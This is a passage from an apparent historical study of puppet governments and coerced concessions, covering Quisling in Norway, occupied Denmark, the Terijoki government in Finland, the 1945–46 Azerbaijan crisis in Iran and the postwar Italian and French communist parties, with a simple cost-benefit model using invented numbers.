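Vidkun Quisling, a former defense minister who led a small fascist party, Nasjonal Samling, used this confusion to claim power. His party had won about 2 percent of the vote and no seats in 1936. Quisling had met Hitler in Berlin in December 1939, but he had no following in the army or the civil service. At about 7:30 on the evening of 9 April he went on the radio in Oslo, announced that the government had fled and that he was now prime minister, and told Norwegians to stop resisting. He named his ministers, several of whom he had never asked. He also ordered an officer near Elverum, where the real government had taken refuge, to arrest its members, but the officer refused.

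Hitler decided to back Quisling. The next day Bräuer went to Elverum and told King Haakon VII to appoint him. Haakon told his cabinet that he could not appoint a man whom neither the people nor parliament trusted, and that he would abdicate if the ministers felt they had to accept. The ministers supported the king. On 11 April German planes bombed the village where he and the cabinet were staying.

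In Oslo, Quisling proved useless to the Germans because hardly anyone would obey him. On 15 April they replaced him with an Administrative Council, which the Norwegian Supreme Court set up to run the occupied districts. He returned in 1942 as head of a puppet government under a German commissioner. A Norwegian firing squad shot him in October 1945.

Many argue, with good reason, that Quisling stiffened the resistance he was supposed to end. On the evening of 9 April, the fleeing Norwegian parliament had agreed to hear the German terms. It could conceivably have reached a settlement like the one Haakon's elder brother, King Christian X of Denmark, had accepted that morning. Germany's insistence on Quisling ruled that out.

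But the cabinet first refused some fourteen hours before Quisling's broadcast, so he cannot have caused that refusal. Britain had promised help, and German bombing would have hardened opinion in any case. Defeat later softened opinion. In June, after the Allied troops had left and the Norwegian army had surrendered, parliamentary leaders in Oslo asked the king to abdicate so that they could reach an arrangement with the Germans, but he refused. So Quisling probably did not create the will to fight, but he ruled out a compromise during the few days when it mattered most.

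### Why the answers differed

| | Czechoslovakia, Sept. 1938 | Czech lands, March 1939 | Denmark, April 1940 | Norway, April 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain (w) | Mountains and bunkers, but Germany on three sides | Fortified border gone | Small, flat, with a land border | Mountains and long distances |
| Warning time (w) | Months | Hours; earlier warnings disbelieved | Hours; earlier warnings not acted on | Hours; earlier warnings mostly not acted on |
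| Allied help (w and q) | Withdrawn | None | None in reach | Britain promised it |
| Treatment offered (L) | Loss of the borderlands | Autonomy under German rule | Independence on paper | As in Denmark, then Quisling |
| Unity of government | President against most generals | President far from his cabinet | King and cabinet agreed | King and cabinet agreed |

Denmark and Norway are the most useful pair to compare because the attacker, the date and the written terms were nearly the same. The attack was already under way in both countries, so q was 1 and the yielding condition simplifies to L < 1 − w + C. For Denmark, as for Hácha, w was close to zero. The right-hand side was therefore above 1, so giving in made sense even if Germany broke every promise.

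Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the Norwegians gave themselves a 40 percent chance of success with British help and put the damage from a war at 0.2. They should then have given in only if L was below 0.8. Terms like Denmark's, taken at face value, might have met that test, but a Quisling government would not have. The cabinet refused before it heard of Quisling, so it may not have believed the German promises. It may also have cared about honor.

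Geography, which the numbers don't measure, also mattered. The Danish ministers made their decision with German soldiers already in Copenhagen, whereas Norway's leaders could escape by train and keep refusing as long as they stayed out of reach.

Warning time helped less than one might expect. Czechoslovakia had months of warning and used them to prepare, but it still gave in. Denmark had several days' notice but held back for fear of provoking Germany. Warning raises w only if the government acts on it, and leaders often worried that acting would raise q or lose them an ally.

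The availability of allied help best fits the outcomes. Czechoslovakia no longer wanted to fight once it had lost that help, and Norway fought when it was offered help. But four decisions are too few to be conclusive, and Finland refused Soviet demands in 1939 even though no ally had committed to fight for it. The Baltic states gave in to Soviet ultimatums in June 1940, when Soviet troops were already based on their soil.

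### What Denmark got for giving in

For three years Denmark was better off than any other country under German occupation. Its parliament and local councils kept working, and Denmark and Germany still dealt with each other through their foreign ministries. Olesen notes that Danes consumed more calories per head than anyone in Europe except the Swedes and the Swiss. In a parliamentary election in March 1943, the parties that cooperated with Germany won 94.5 percent of the vote and the Danish Nazis 2 percent. While this cooperation lasted, Germany left Denmark's roughly 8,000 Jews alone. When it moved against them in October 1943, most escaped to Sweden.

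In return Germany got food, quiet and an occupation that needed few of its own people. At times more than 50,000 Danish workers were building German fortifications on the coast of Jutland, and the Danish central bank financed the work. Denmark's political concessions grew steadily. On German orders, it removed four anti-Nazi politicians from public life. In 1941 it interned more than 300 communists in breach of its own constitution, and parliament later passed a law to justify this. That November Denmark joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against communism, and Danes held their first large demonstrations against the government.

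Much of this pressure worked without an explicit threat. The ministers were afraid that Germany would put the Danish Nazis in power, and they discussed the danger at 26 meetings between the invasion and early July 1940. The Germans learned to exploit that fear, although most of them did not want a Danish Nazi government, since it would have had no popular support and might have disrupted the food deliveries. Quisling's government in Norway, which lasted six days, had shown that such a government could fail.

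The arrangement broke down in the summer of 1943. Germany was losing battles, Mussolini had fallen, and many Danes wrongly thought the war was nearly over. Sabotage and strikes spread. At the end of August Hitler demanded that the government declare a state of emergency, ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The parties refused, and the government stopped work. On 29 August the German army disarmed the Danish forces in fighting that killed 23 Danish and 5 German soldiers, more than had died in the invasion. Denmark had no better chance of winning a battle than in 1940, but giving in now meant executing Danes on Germany's behalf, and few people still believed they would have to live with Germany for generations.

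## The Terijoki government in Finland, 1939–1940

After Finland refused Soviet demands for territory in the autumn of 1939, the Red Army invaded on 30 November. The next day Moscow announced a new Finnish government, led by a Finnish communist who had lived in Russia for two decades. Finns called it the Terijoki government, after the border village where it supposedly sat. Although one of the largest armies in the world backed it, the government never got near Helsinki.

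### Demands without an ultimatum

On 5 October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet premier and foreign minister, invited the Finns to Moscow to discuss "concrete political questions". Estonia had just accepted Soviet bases, and Latvia and Lithuania were about to. Finland sent Juho Paasikivi, its envoy in Stockholm, instead of its foreign minister. On 12 October, the day the talks began, Finland ordered its whole field army to mobilize under the name "additional refresher training", according to talvisota.fi's *Additional refresher training (YH) of autumn 1939*.

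Besides the base at Hanko and the islands, Stalin wanted to move the border on the Karelian Isthmus, northwest of Leningrad, so that it was 70 kilometers from the city instead of 32. In return, he offered twice as much land in Soviet Karelia. *Stalin's Finland Fiasco* (Keyes, 1985) quotes him as saying, "We are the only ones that simple." But the land was ordinary, and Finland would have lost its main fortifications, much as Czechoslovakia had under the Munich Agreement.

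Paasikivi favored concessions, as did Marshal Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, a former tsarist general who had led the winning side, the Whites, in Finland's civil war of 1918. The cabinet overruled them because it feared that these demands would lead to others, and many ministers doubted that the Soviets would attack. Before the talks, the foreign minister told Paasikivi to forget that Russia was a great power. The Finnish historian Kimmo Rentola told Moore, in *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola*, that the Finns did not expect an offensive in midwinter, or one without an ultimatum first.

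Moscow sent Finland no ultimatum. Vihavainen (1987), in *The Soviet Decision for War against Finland, November 1939*, thinks that one might have shaken Finnish opinion badly, and that without it nobody could have persuaded parliament to give up territory. He explains the omission by ideology, saying that a state that claimed to have a new kind of foreign policy could not openly threaten war for land. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because Molotov had openly threatened the Baltic states that same autumn, according to Spencer (2015), in *Stalinism and the Soviet-Finnish War of 1939-40*, and they received ultimatums the following June. But Vihavainen is probably right about the effect on Finland. When the talks ended on 13 November, Stalin told his war council that war was coming. Moscow then fell silent, and most Finns relaxed. The actual chance that the army would come, q, was close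 to 1, while the Finnish estimate of it was low and perhaps falling.

On 26 November Moscow accused Finnish gunners of killing four Soviet soldiers at the border village of Mainila. Historians who have used the Russian archives agree that the Soviets invented the incident. Spencer found that Andrei Zhdanov, the Leningrad party chief, cut the casualty figures from the army's message to its own troops. Finland proposed that both sides withdraw from the border, then decided to pull back alone, but Molotov broke off relations before the Finnish envoy could deliver news of that decision.

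Soviet bombers appeared over Helsinki on the morning of the invasion. Many people thought this was another attempt to frighten Finland into giving up land, according to Museo Militaria's *Winter war*. The planes returned in the afternoon and bombed the city.

### Assembling a government

Otto Kuusinen was education minister in the Reds' short-lived 1918 government. He fled to Russia when they lost the civil war and rose to become a secretary of the Comintern. *The Finnish Communists and the Winter War* (Rentola 1998), which draws on Comintern and Finnish police archives, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Stalin's purges had killed every other traditional communist leader who was well known in Finland. When Stalin called Kuusinen to his office on 10 November, the Comintern had only five Finns available for a cabinet, one of them already retired. Moscow added a Finnish-born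 Red Army general and a Karelian, and fetched surviving Finns from the prison camps, including Kuusinen's son Esa, who became a government secretary.

The cabinet's "people's army" also came from the Soviet side of the border. In November the Leningrad military district received orders to form a division of ethnic Finns and Karelians.

Moscow also wanted Arvo Tuominen, the general secretary of the banned Finnish Communist Party, who had lived in Stockholm since 1937. In November he received an order to return for an urgent task, and declined, citing poor health. In Keyes's account, which goes back to Tuominen himself, a courier told him he was to be prime minister, and he refused because the purges, the pact with Hitler and the coming war had disillusioned him. The archives make him look less principled. When the war began, he helped organize Swedish communist activities connected with the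 Red Army's plan to cut Finland in two. According to Rentola, he began to approach Finnish Social Democrats only after the advance had stalled and he could see that the workers were not following Kuusinen. He broke with Moscow for good in May 1940.

The new government's declaration appeared in Moscow on 1 December. It had supposedly been picked up from a radio station in Terijoki, but no such station existed. In the translation that Red Star Publishers reprinted, Kuusinen's ministers claimed that people had already risen in various parts of the country and that some soldiers had changed sides. They invited the Red Army to help and promised a democratic republic instead of a Soviet one. They also promised an eight-hour working day, which Finland had had since 1917. On 2 December Kuusinen signed a treaty in Moscow with Stalin present. It gave the Soviet Union everything it had asked for in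 October, and Finland nearly half of Soviet Karelia.

Molotov could now tell the League of Nations that there was no war. In a telegram printed in the League's report on the invasion (League of Nations, 1939), he wrote that the Soviet Union had peaceful relations with the Democratic Republic of Finland, and that the men who had complained to the League did not represent the Finnish people. The League expelled the Soviet Union despite these claims.

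Vihavainen argues that the Terijoki government, which looks absurd now, could have worked. Soviet doctrine allowed troops to support a revolution that had asked for help, but not to conquer land, so Moscow set up a government of this kind whenever it retook part of the old Russian Empire. He thinks that if the Finns had hardly fought, even a critical historian might have believed the Soviet story. D. N. Pritt, a British member of parliament, predicted in 1940 that within a few months nobody would call Kuusinen's government a puppet. On this reading, the army was supposed to win quickly with or without an uprising, and the government's main purpose was to explain the victory afterward.

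### Why Moscow expected a quick victory

Stalin's informants had little reason to tell him that Finland would fight. On 26 October, Tuominen falsely reported that the secret party organization was in place, that mobilized soldiers were running away, and that the party would have "something to strike with" at the decisive moment. Rentola suspects that Tuominen was bluffing because he expected Finland to make a deal, in which case nobody would check his claims.

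Soviet intelligence was no better. Its new station chiefs reached Helsinki only about three weeks before the invasion, because Moscow had recalled their predecessors and shot them. Kuusinen had seen no sign of revolution in Finland that summer, but by late September, when Moscow let him write to his comrades there again, he was telling them that the fist of the proletariat was about to rise. Soviet spies in London reported accurately that Mannerheim wanted to make concessions, which may have made Finland look weaker than it was.

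Eastern Poland had fallen easily in September, and Stalin assumed Finland's defenses would collapse within two weeks. Soviet prisoners later said their political officer had promised they would be in Helsinki by 21 December, Stalin's birthday.

### The Finnish communists stay loyal

Moscow had some reason to think it had supporters in Finland. The Whites had executed thousands of Reds or let them starve after the civil war, and communism still appealed to many industrial workers and to the rural poor in the north.

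On 16 October the Finnish police arrested 272 leading communists and were surprised to find no sign of organized activity against the government. The police in Kuopio, a town once known as the "Moscow of Finland", reported that even communists now wanted to defend the country or were at least loyal to the government. One man who had trained as an officer in the Red Army said he would gladly take up a rifle for Finland. The Social Democrats in the cabinet insisted on releasing the prisoners. Most went home after three days, and the police ultimately kept only one.

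People under arrest have good reason to sound patriotic, so the interrogations alone would prove little, but Finnish communists' behavior during the war is consistent with what they said. The police arrested no civilians for trying to impede the war effort. They held 199 people on political grounds, all for past deeds or for things they had said. Between 1941 and 1944, when Finland fought the Soviet Union again, this time alongside Germany, the police arrested hundreds of communists for sabotage and related activities. So Finnish communists were capable of resisting their government, but in 1939 they mostly chose not to.

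Rentola gives several reasons. In 1937 the Agrarians and Social Democrats, enemies in the civil war, had formed their first government together. Trade unions recovered and social reforms followed, so workers had more to lose than a few years earlier. The quick releases in October may have helped too, by showing that even communists still had some rights.

News from Russia had also become frightening. Many Finnish communists had relatives or close friends there, but Moscow had banned correspondence since 1937, and the only news came from refugees who had made it back and described the terror. Many on the left still believed that a socialist state could not start a war. When the wife of Mauri Ryömä, the best-known communist leader still in Finland, telephoned him to say that Russian planes were bombing Helsinki, he told her they were only dropping leaflets.

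In the first days of the war, Soviet bombers hit workers' housing hard. Spencer blames the bombing of Helsinki on an apparent misunderstanding in the Baltic fleet. Molotov denied that it had happened, which did not convince people whose homes had burned. A Helsinki worker who stayed in the party all his life said he could accept the bombing of the bourgeoisie, "but shooting workers is too much".

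Moscow also discouraged the few who might have helped. Kuusinen's government called on Finnish soldiers to rebel, but the Red Army arrested the handful of communists who defected and shot some of them as spies. One survivor was free but still living in Siberia in 1963, when he wrote to the party in Helsinki for a certificate that he had been a communist in his youth. His children's schoolmates were tormenting them because their father was a Finn and, they thought, possibly a spy.

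Some communists were willing to act but were waiting for the Red Army. A group of prisoners at Riihimäki, north of Helsinki, planned to mutiny when it approached, but it never did. Young communists in Kemi, Tampere and near Helsinki were more or less ready for guerrilla war, but they had no weapons, and the Red Army's failures discouraged them. Like Tuominen, they might have done more for Kuusinen if his side had been winning.

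### Two months without talks

The puppet government probably kept Moscow from getting the deal it had wanted in October. On 1 December Finland formed a new cabinet that was ready to make further concessions, with Risto Ryti as prime minister and the Social Democratic leader Väinö Tanner as foreign minister. The cabinet asked for talks through Sweden, but Moscow answered on 4 December that it recognized only the People's Government. Moscow also rejected American mediation, and when the German ambassador raised the subject on 7 January, Molotov told him it was too late.

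By then the war was no longer about islands and a border. The yielding condition shows how much difference this made. The numbers are again invented, with the war damage C set at 0.3 throughout.

| | Loss from giving in (L) | Chance of attack (q), as Finns saw it | Chance of success in war (w) | Giving in is better if L is below | Finland's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1939: bases and a new border | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 | Refuse |
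| December 1939: Kuusinen | 1.0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 | Fight |
| March 1940: more land, but independence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.20 | Accept |

With these numbers, Finland would have accepted the October terms in December, once it knew the threat was real. The new cabinet's request for talks suggests that this was roughly true. But Stalin had committed himself to Kuusinen's government, and no Finnish government could negotiate its own replacement.

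On 10 January the left-wing writer Hella Wuolijoki, with Tanner's permission, began secret talks in Stockholm with the Soviet ambassador, Alexandra Kollontai. On 29 January Moscow let Helsinki know it was willing to deal with the Ryti government after all. According to talvisota.fi's *Peace negotiations*, no firsthand archival source explains the change. Rentola infers that Moscow feared British and French intervention. The timing fits, since Soviet intelligence knew by January that both countries were preparing to help Finland. Stalin may also have wanted a political way out in case his next offensive failed.

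In February 1940 the Red Army broke through on the Karelian Isthmus, and on 9 March the Finnish commander there reported that the front might hold for some days, or a few weeks at best. Sweden and Norway would not let Allied troops through. Finland signed a harsh peace on the night of 12 March, but its government stayed in place.

### An army that could not win quickly

The unity of the Finns mattered mainly because it helped their army hold out until Stalin faced a serious risk of war with Britain and France. Kuusinen had even less of a following than Quisling would have in Norway four months later, but the Baltic governments that Moscow installed the next summer did not need much of one either, because Soviet troops already controlled the territory. Keyes calls the Kuusinen government a very near miss, and the Finnish army's own assessment in March supports him. If Stalin had been willing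 to fight for a few more weeks and risk that wider war, he could probably have put Kuusinen in Helsinki by force, despite the Finns' unity.

Finland therefore does not test the strong claim. It would support the claim only if subversion had failed there for lack of an army.

The case counts a little against the weak claim, but how much depends on the date. In October many Finnish ministers did not believe that the Red Army would come, so the Soviet demands had little credible force behind them. By December the ministers knew it had come, but they also thought they had some chance of holding it off, and they did so for two months. Kuusinen could not make up for the army's slowness, because the Finns most likely to help him were waiting for it to arrive.

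## Iranian Azerbaijan, 1945–1946

Unlike the Terijoki government, the government that took office in Tabriz in December 1945 governed a province, under the protection of Soviet troops. Tabriz is the main city of Iranian Azerbaijan, a region in northwestern Iran where most people speak Azerbaijani, a Turkic language, rather than Persian. The troops left by early May 1946. The government lasted another seven months and then fell in little more than a week.

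British and Soviet forces had occupied Iran in August 1941, partly to open a supply route to the Soviet Union. In a treaty in January 1942, they promised to leave within six months of the end of the war, a deadline that fell on 2 March 1946.

### An order from Moscow

On 6 July 1945 the Politburo, the Soviet party's top committee, ordered Mir Jafar Bagirov, the party leader of Soviet Azerbaijan, to organize a separatist movement across the border in Iran. The order, printed in the Wilson Center's *Decree of the CC CPSU Politburo to Mir Bagirov* (1945), required him to create an Azerbaijan Democratic Party out of the local branch of the Tudeh, Iran's existing pro-Soviet party. He was also to recruit Kurds, start three newspapers, and form combat groups with foreign-made weapons, presumably so that nobody could trace them to Moscow. He received a million rubles in foreign currency to pay for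 the movement and for parliamentary elections.

Two weeks earlier, Stalin had ordered drilling teams attached to the Soviet army's headquarters in northern Iran to look for oil there. Iran had refused him an oil concession in the autumn of 1944. In *Iranian Azerbaijan*, a study based largely on archives in Baku, Gasanly concludes that Stalin decided to use the Azerbaijani movement to get the oil.

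The movement's slogans addressed real problems. They promised land to peasants, better water supplies, schools and courts in local languages, and at least half of the province's taxes for local needs. Iran's prime minister, discussing the province with Stalin in 1946, maintained that the Azerbaijanis had no language of their own. The previous shah had tried to suppress local and tribal power, and according to the Encyclopaedia Iranica, the collapse of government control during the occupation gave local forces an opportunity. The historian Louise Fawcett strongly emphasizes these local conditions, and MERIP's *Fawcett, Iran and the Cold War* (1993), a review of her book, describes this as a welcome correction to earlier accounts.

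Moscow still heavily influenced the party. Bagirov chose its leader, Jafar Pishevari, a newspaper editor and former communist official who had spent ten years in an Iranian prison. The Tudeh's leaders objected to the whole scheme and wrote to Moscow that all the Soviet Union's enemies together could not have invented anything more damaging. In October the Politburo replaced the word "separatism" in its order with "autonomy".

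### The roadblock at Qazvin

In mid-November armed partisans began taking over police posts. On 17 November they disarmed the gendarmes and a platoon of Iranian soldiers in the town of Sarab, as Bagirov and Maslennikov (1945) reported in *Telegram from Baku to Moscow, 'Additional Information Received from Tabriz'*. Iran's war minister asked the Soviets to let reinforcements through to Tabriz. He got no answer, and on 19 November a column set out from Tehran anyway.

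According to a British summary in the Qatar Digital Library's *Persia. Diaries. Tehran Intelligence Summaries*, a Russian staff officer then warned the leading troops that his side would fire if they continued. They drove on until they met a Soviet battalion blocking the road outside Qazvin with four tanks and two armored cars. The rest of the column halted a few miles short of the town. An American officer who drove out three days later found the column's commander still waiting for orders, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department (1945).

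Two of Stalin's military chiefs, Nikolai Bulganin and Alexander Antonov, advised him on 20 November not to object to the Iranian troops. He overruled them, and Antonov instructed the Soviet commanders to keep any Iranian reinforcements out of their zone.

The leaders of Pishevari's party had told Baku that they could deal with the local police and gendarmes as long as Iranian troops stayed away. They held an election, in which women voted for the first time in Iran, and on 12 December a new assembly in Tabriz made Pishevari prime minister. Over the next week his side disarmed the Iranian garrisons in the province. The new government handed out land and executed some landowners. That winter Kurds set up their own republic at Mahabad, southwest of Tabriz, with Soviet equipment and training.

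The most important military support for the takeover was a Soviet roadblock, which cut off the garrisons in Tabriz from the only army that could relieve them. Soviet soldiers therefore did not need to storm the city.

### Qavam's bargaining

Ahmad Qavam became prime minister of Iran in late January 1946, with a parliamentary majority of two votes, and flew to Moscow in February. The Wilson Center's *Reception of Prime Minister of Iran Qavam os-Saltaneh* (1946) contains the Soviet minutes of his first talk with Stalin. Stalin wanted oil, and Qavam agreed in principle, but he explained that a prime minister could be imprisoned for discussing oil while foreign troops were in Iran. He needed a new parliament to change that law, and another law forbade elections until the troops had left.

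The Soviet army could occupy northern Iran for years, but it could not ratify an oil agreement, and its presence gave Qavam a legal excuse not to offer one. Stalin said Qavam would stay in power only while the army was in Iran, and Qavam answered that he might lose his post if it did not leave.

Qavam also told Stalin, in strict confidence, that he would like to replace the shah with a republic. Two days later he had dropped the idea. Gasanly recounts that when Stalin read this in Molotov's report, he wrote "Dirty swine!" on the first page.

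The 2 March deadline passed while Qavam was still in Moscow. At the final, eighteen-minute talk, he mentioned that he had to protest against the troops' staying, but called this "only the form", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation between Cde. I. V. Stalin and Prime Minister* (1946). On 6 March the United States asked Moscow to withdraw its troops immediately. Two days later the American secretary of state told the British that he would take the matter to the United Nations Security Council if the troops stayed, as Byrnes's telegram *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Gallman)* (1946) shows. Qavam returned to Tehran and, on American and British advice, complained to the Council himself.

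For a while Moscow seemed to be preparing to stay. In mid-March Bagirov and Maslennikov reported that the British consul in Tabriz had been trying to photograph trains bringing in Soviet tanks and aircraft (*Message from Bagirov to Stalin and Molotov about Withdrawal of Troops*, 1946). But on 14 March Bagirov warned Pishevari that the army might have to leave. On 24 March, the day before the Security Council was due to discuss Iran, Stalin ordered the withdrawal to begin at once and finish by 10 May. Moscow radio announced the withdrawal with the reservation "if nothing unforeseen happens", according to the newspaper report *Remaining Troops in Persia* (Papers Past).

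On 4 April Stalin got his oil agreement. *Message from Prime Minister Ahmad Qavam to Ambassador Sadchikov* (1946) set out a joint company in which the Soviet side would hold 51 percent of the shares for the first 25 years. A new Iranian parliament still had to approve it within seven months of 24 March.

### Why Stalin withdrew

President Harry Truman later claimed credit for the Soviet withdrawal. In April 1952 he told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum with a fixed deadline. Two hours later a White House spokesman said Truman had meant only the note of 6 March 1946, in which Washington expressed its "earnest hope" that the troops would leave. After leaving office, Truman again said he had threatened Stalin, claiming he had let him know that American forces were preparing to move.

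In *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, Thorpe (1978) shows how historians came to repeat the story of the ultimatum. No record of one has turned up in State or Defense Department files. Averell Harriman, the ambassador who was supposed to have delivered it, had already left Moscow and could not recall it. George Kennan, who was running the embassy, did not remember it either. Thorpe suggests that Truman may have confused alerting American troops in Austria with telling Stalin about it. By 1980, according to Time's *Good Old Days*, Senator Henry Jackson was saying that Truman had threatened to drop an atomic bomb unless the Soviets left within 48 hours.

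Without the ultimatum, American pressure consisted of a polite note and the prospect of a public quarrel at the United Nations. This pressure probably had some effect, given the date of Stalin's order and Bagirov's mention of international developments when he warned Pishevari.

Oil is also a strong explanation for the withdrawal. Stalin gave the order eleven days before he had a written agreement, but Qavam had already agreed in principle, and a new Soviet ambassador, Ivan Sadchikov, had arrived in Tehran to continue the talks. Stalin was still pursuing the oil that autumn. When he learned that Sadchikov had let the deadline pass, he used *Cable Nº 19815 from I. Stalin* (1946) to demand a note insisting that Qavam carry out the agreement.

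These explanations are compatible, since pressure from the Security Council and Qavam's offer both gave Stalin reason to withdraw. How much each mattered to him is unknown. Gasanly found nothing in the Soviet archives to clarify his reasons, and *Revisiting the Iranian Crisis of 1946* (Fawcett, 2022) still lists the main actors' motives among the matters that need more work. Stalin gave an explanation six weeks later, but he was trying to calm down the man he gave it to, so it may not reflect his actual reasons.

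### Stalin's letter to Pishevari

By May Pishevari was furious that Moscow had pushed him into talks with Qavam, who he expected would cheat them both. "You will get no oil," he told Sadchikov. He said that the Soviets had praised him to the heavens and were now pushing him into an abyss, and he offered to capture Tehran if they would let him. Sadchikov asked what forces he had. Pishevari said he had an army of 10,000 and about 15,000 volunteers. He added bitterly that he had once had tanks and aircraft too, but they had been taken back. Sadchikov told him that this was not enough and that a war might draw in the great powers.

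Stalin replied on 8 May. Moscow cabled the text to Sadchikov in *Letter, I. V. Stalin to Cde. Pishevari* (1946), telling him to read it to Pishevari but not to let him have it. In the letter, *Joseph V. Stalin to Ja'far Pishevari* (1946), Stalin wrote that Iran was not ready for revolution because it had few workers, its peasants were not yet very active, and it had not just lost a war, as Russia had in 1905 and 1917. He conceded that Pishevari "could have counted on a success" if Soviet troops had stayed. But they had to leave, he wrote, because their presence gave the British an excuse to remain in Egypt and Greece, and the Americans in China and Iceland.

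Stalin said he had used a technique familiar to every revolutionary. A movement that wants minimal concessions has to demand far more, to "create a threat for the government". He said Pishevari should now support Qavam and settle for what he could get.

The letter frankly describes compellence through a local partner, but it doesn't fully explain Stalin's motives. He did not mention oil, although he had secured the oil agreement only a month before. His remark about the troops also helped his argument, since someone who cannot win ought to bargain. Still, he had little reason to invent the remark, because it in effect told an angry ally that Moscow's own decision had cost him his revolution. It also matches what Stalin had done at Qazvin.

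Pishevari's movement frightened Tehran mainly because the Red Army stood behind it, so Stalin gave up most of his leverage when he withdrew the army before securing the oil concession.

Moscow also instructed Sadchikov that day to stop Pishevari from breaking with Qavam, and held out little hope that Tehran would let the province keep its own regular troops (Lozovsky, 1946, *Telegram, Lozovsky to I. V. Sadchikov*).

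### The collapse

Over the following months Pishevari's side gave up most of what it had. It turned its parliament into a provincial council, dissolved its government, accepted a governor-general, sent most of its militia home and handed over the district of Zanjan. These concessions raised the assurance problem again, since Pishevari's side had only Qavam's word that he would demand nothing more.

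The chance that the Red Army would come back still protected Tabriz, but Tehran thought this less and less likely. In October American diplomats heard that the shah did not believe the Soviets would invade, and Qavam dropped his Tudeh ministers. In November Qavam announced that he would send troops into Azerbaijan to supervise elections. Sadchikov gave him "a friendly admonition" to abandon the plan, according to the Northern Advocate's *Persia Flouts Soviet* (1946). Le Rougetel, the British ambassador, reported in *Persian Situation* (1946) that the United States had told Qavam he was justified, and that holding back under Soviet pressure would make it harder to protect Iran's independence.

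Moscow advised the leaders in Tabriz to protest and to campaign in the press and on the radio, but they asked for weapons. *Message from Bagirov to Stalin with Reply of the Azerbaijani Democrats* (Bagirov, 1946) contains their letter, in which they counted 37,000 government troops gathering around them, with armored cars and aircraft. They had four cannon, including those of the Kurds, and no shells. Bagirov supported the request on the condition that they use the weapons only for defense.

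The Iranian army attacked early on 4 December. *Memo to Bagirov from Kuliyev about Qavam* (Kuliyev, 1946) relays a message from Tabriz claiming that the defenders had held their positions for twelve hours. Stalin's answer arrived a week later. He wrote that Qavam had the formal right to send troops anywhere in Iran, so further resistance was pointless and the leaders in Tabriz should announce that they did not object to the troops. Pishevari disagreed, resigned and left Tabriz. On 12 December an American consular officer drove through the city among crowds who cheered his flag, and learned that only a handful of security forces remained. A small Iranian force took over the next evening, according to the U.S. State Department (1946).

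Thousands fled to the Soviet border. Bagirov asked Stalin whether to let them in or drive them off with gunfire, and Moscow opened the crossings for a week. By Gasanly's count, 5,784 people got through, and the Soviets turned back those who came later. Military courts sentenced hundreds of soldiers and militiamen to death. Gasanly also writes that more than 30,000 people died within days, but his only source is a 1956 letter to the Soviet party, so the figure needs better evidence.

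On 12 December the Soviet foreign ministry sent Tehran a note about the oil agreement. Qavam put the agreement to parliament in 1947, a year late, and Time reported that he hinted the Russians had held a pistol to his head when he made it. Parliament refused to ratify it that October. Pishevari had been right about the oil, though Qavam may not have planned from the start for the agreement to fail. In March 1946 Qavam had told the American ambassador that a Soviet concession was inevitable.

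### Troops, orders or thin support

The Iranian army reached Tabriz in December 1946, thirteen months after it had failed to get past Qazvin. Soviet troops had withdrawn in the meantime, but several other things had also changed.

| | November 1945 | December 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops | In the province and across the road from Tehran | Gone since May |
| Weapons for the movement | Moscow supplied them | Moscow had taken back the heavy ones and sent no more |
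| Moscow's instructions | Take over the province | Do not resist |
| American policy | Asked all foreign troops to leave early | Encouraged Iran to advance |

The Iranian army could reach Azerbaijan only because Soviet troops had withdrawn. Stalin's message explains why the collapse was so fast, since Pishevari's men were still in the field a week after the attack and gone within two days of receiving it. If Stalin had told them to fight on, they would probably have lost more slowly. Their leaders talked of guerrilla war in the mountains, and Gasanly thinks Iran would have faced a long civil war without Moscow's restraint. Their strength is hard to judge because Pishevari gave his high figures when he wanted permission to march on Tehran, while his colleagues said they lacked weapons when they wanted guns.

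It is even harder to tell how many people supported the government. The cheering in Tabriz suggests that many were glad to see it go, but with the army expected by nightfall, people had reason to cheer whatever they thought. Some of the government's allies had given up on it. In November Allen (1946), in *The Ambassador in Iran (Allen) to the Secretary of State*, passed on a report that Kurdish leaders, including Qazi Mohammad of the Mahabad republic, felt let down by Moscow and were ready to join an attack on Azerbaijan. After the collapse the shah told Allen that the Tabriz forces had been surprisingly weak, but that the most important factor was everyone's belief in American support. He may have stressed this because Allen was the American ambassador. Peasants who had received land may have liked the government without being willing to die for it, especially after watching it dismantle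 itself on Soviet advice.

The Soviet documents are good evidence of what Moscow ordered and refused, but nobody seems to have recorded what most people in the province wanted. This is one of the better cases for the weak claim, because the party, its leaders and the local grievances all remained after the Soviet army left. The party kept the province for as long as Tehran was unsure whether the army would return.

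## The communist parties of Italy and France, 1944–1948

Pishevari's government in Tabriz fell after the Soviet army left. The Soviet army was never in Italy or France, where the communist parties were far larger than Pishevari's and won millions of votes. Both parties sat in coalition governments after the liberation and lost their ministries in May 1947. Neither tried to seize power. In April 1948 the Italian party and its Socialist allies contested an election and lost to a government that the United States supported with aid, propaganda and secret money.

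### Two very large parties

Communists had led much of the armed resistance to the Germans in both countries, and many of them kept their weapons. *Shots from a Luce Cannon*, a Pentagon historical study, calls the Italian party the largest in Europe outside the Soviet bloc.

| | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 2 million in 1947 | About 800,000 in 1946 |
| Share of the vote | 19 percent in June 1946; 40 percent with the Socialists | 28 percent in November 1946, more than any other party |
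| Highest office | Palmiro Togliatti, deputy prime minister in 1944–45 and then minister of justice | Maurice Thorez, deputy prime minister |
| Trade unions | Strongest group in the main federation, the CGIL | In control of the main federation, the CGT |

Neither party ever ran the interior ministry, which commanded the police, although a communist became interior minister in Finland, a much smaller country, in 1945. The French party received the defense ministry in January 1947, but ministers from other parties ran the army, the navy and the air force.

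### Stalin's advice in 1944

In early 1944 the Allies held southern Italy and the Germans held the north. The king and Marshal Pietro Badoglio, who had removed Mussolini the year before, governed in the south. The antifascist parties refused to serve under them. In January Togliatti, who was in Moscow, helped Dimitrov draft instructions forbidding communists to join Badoglio's cabinet.

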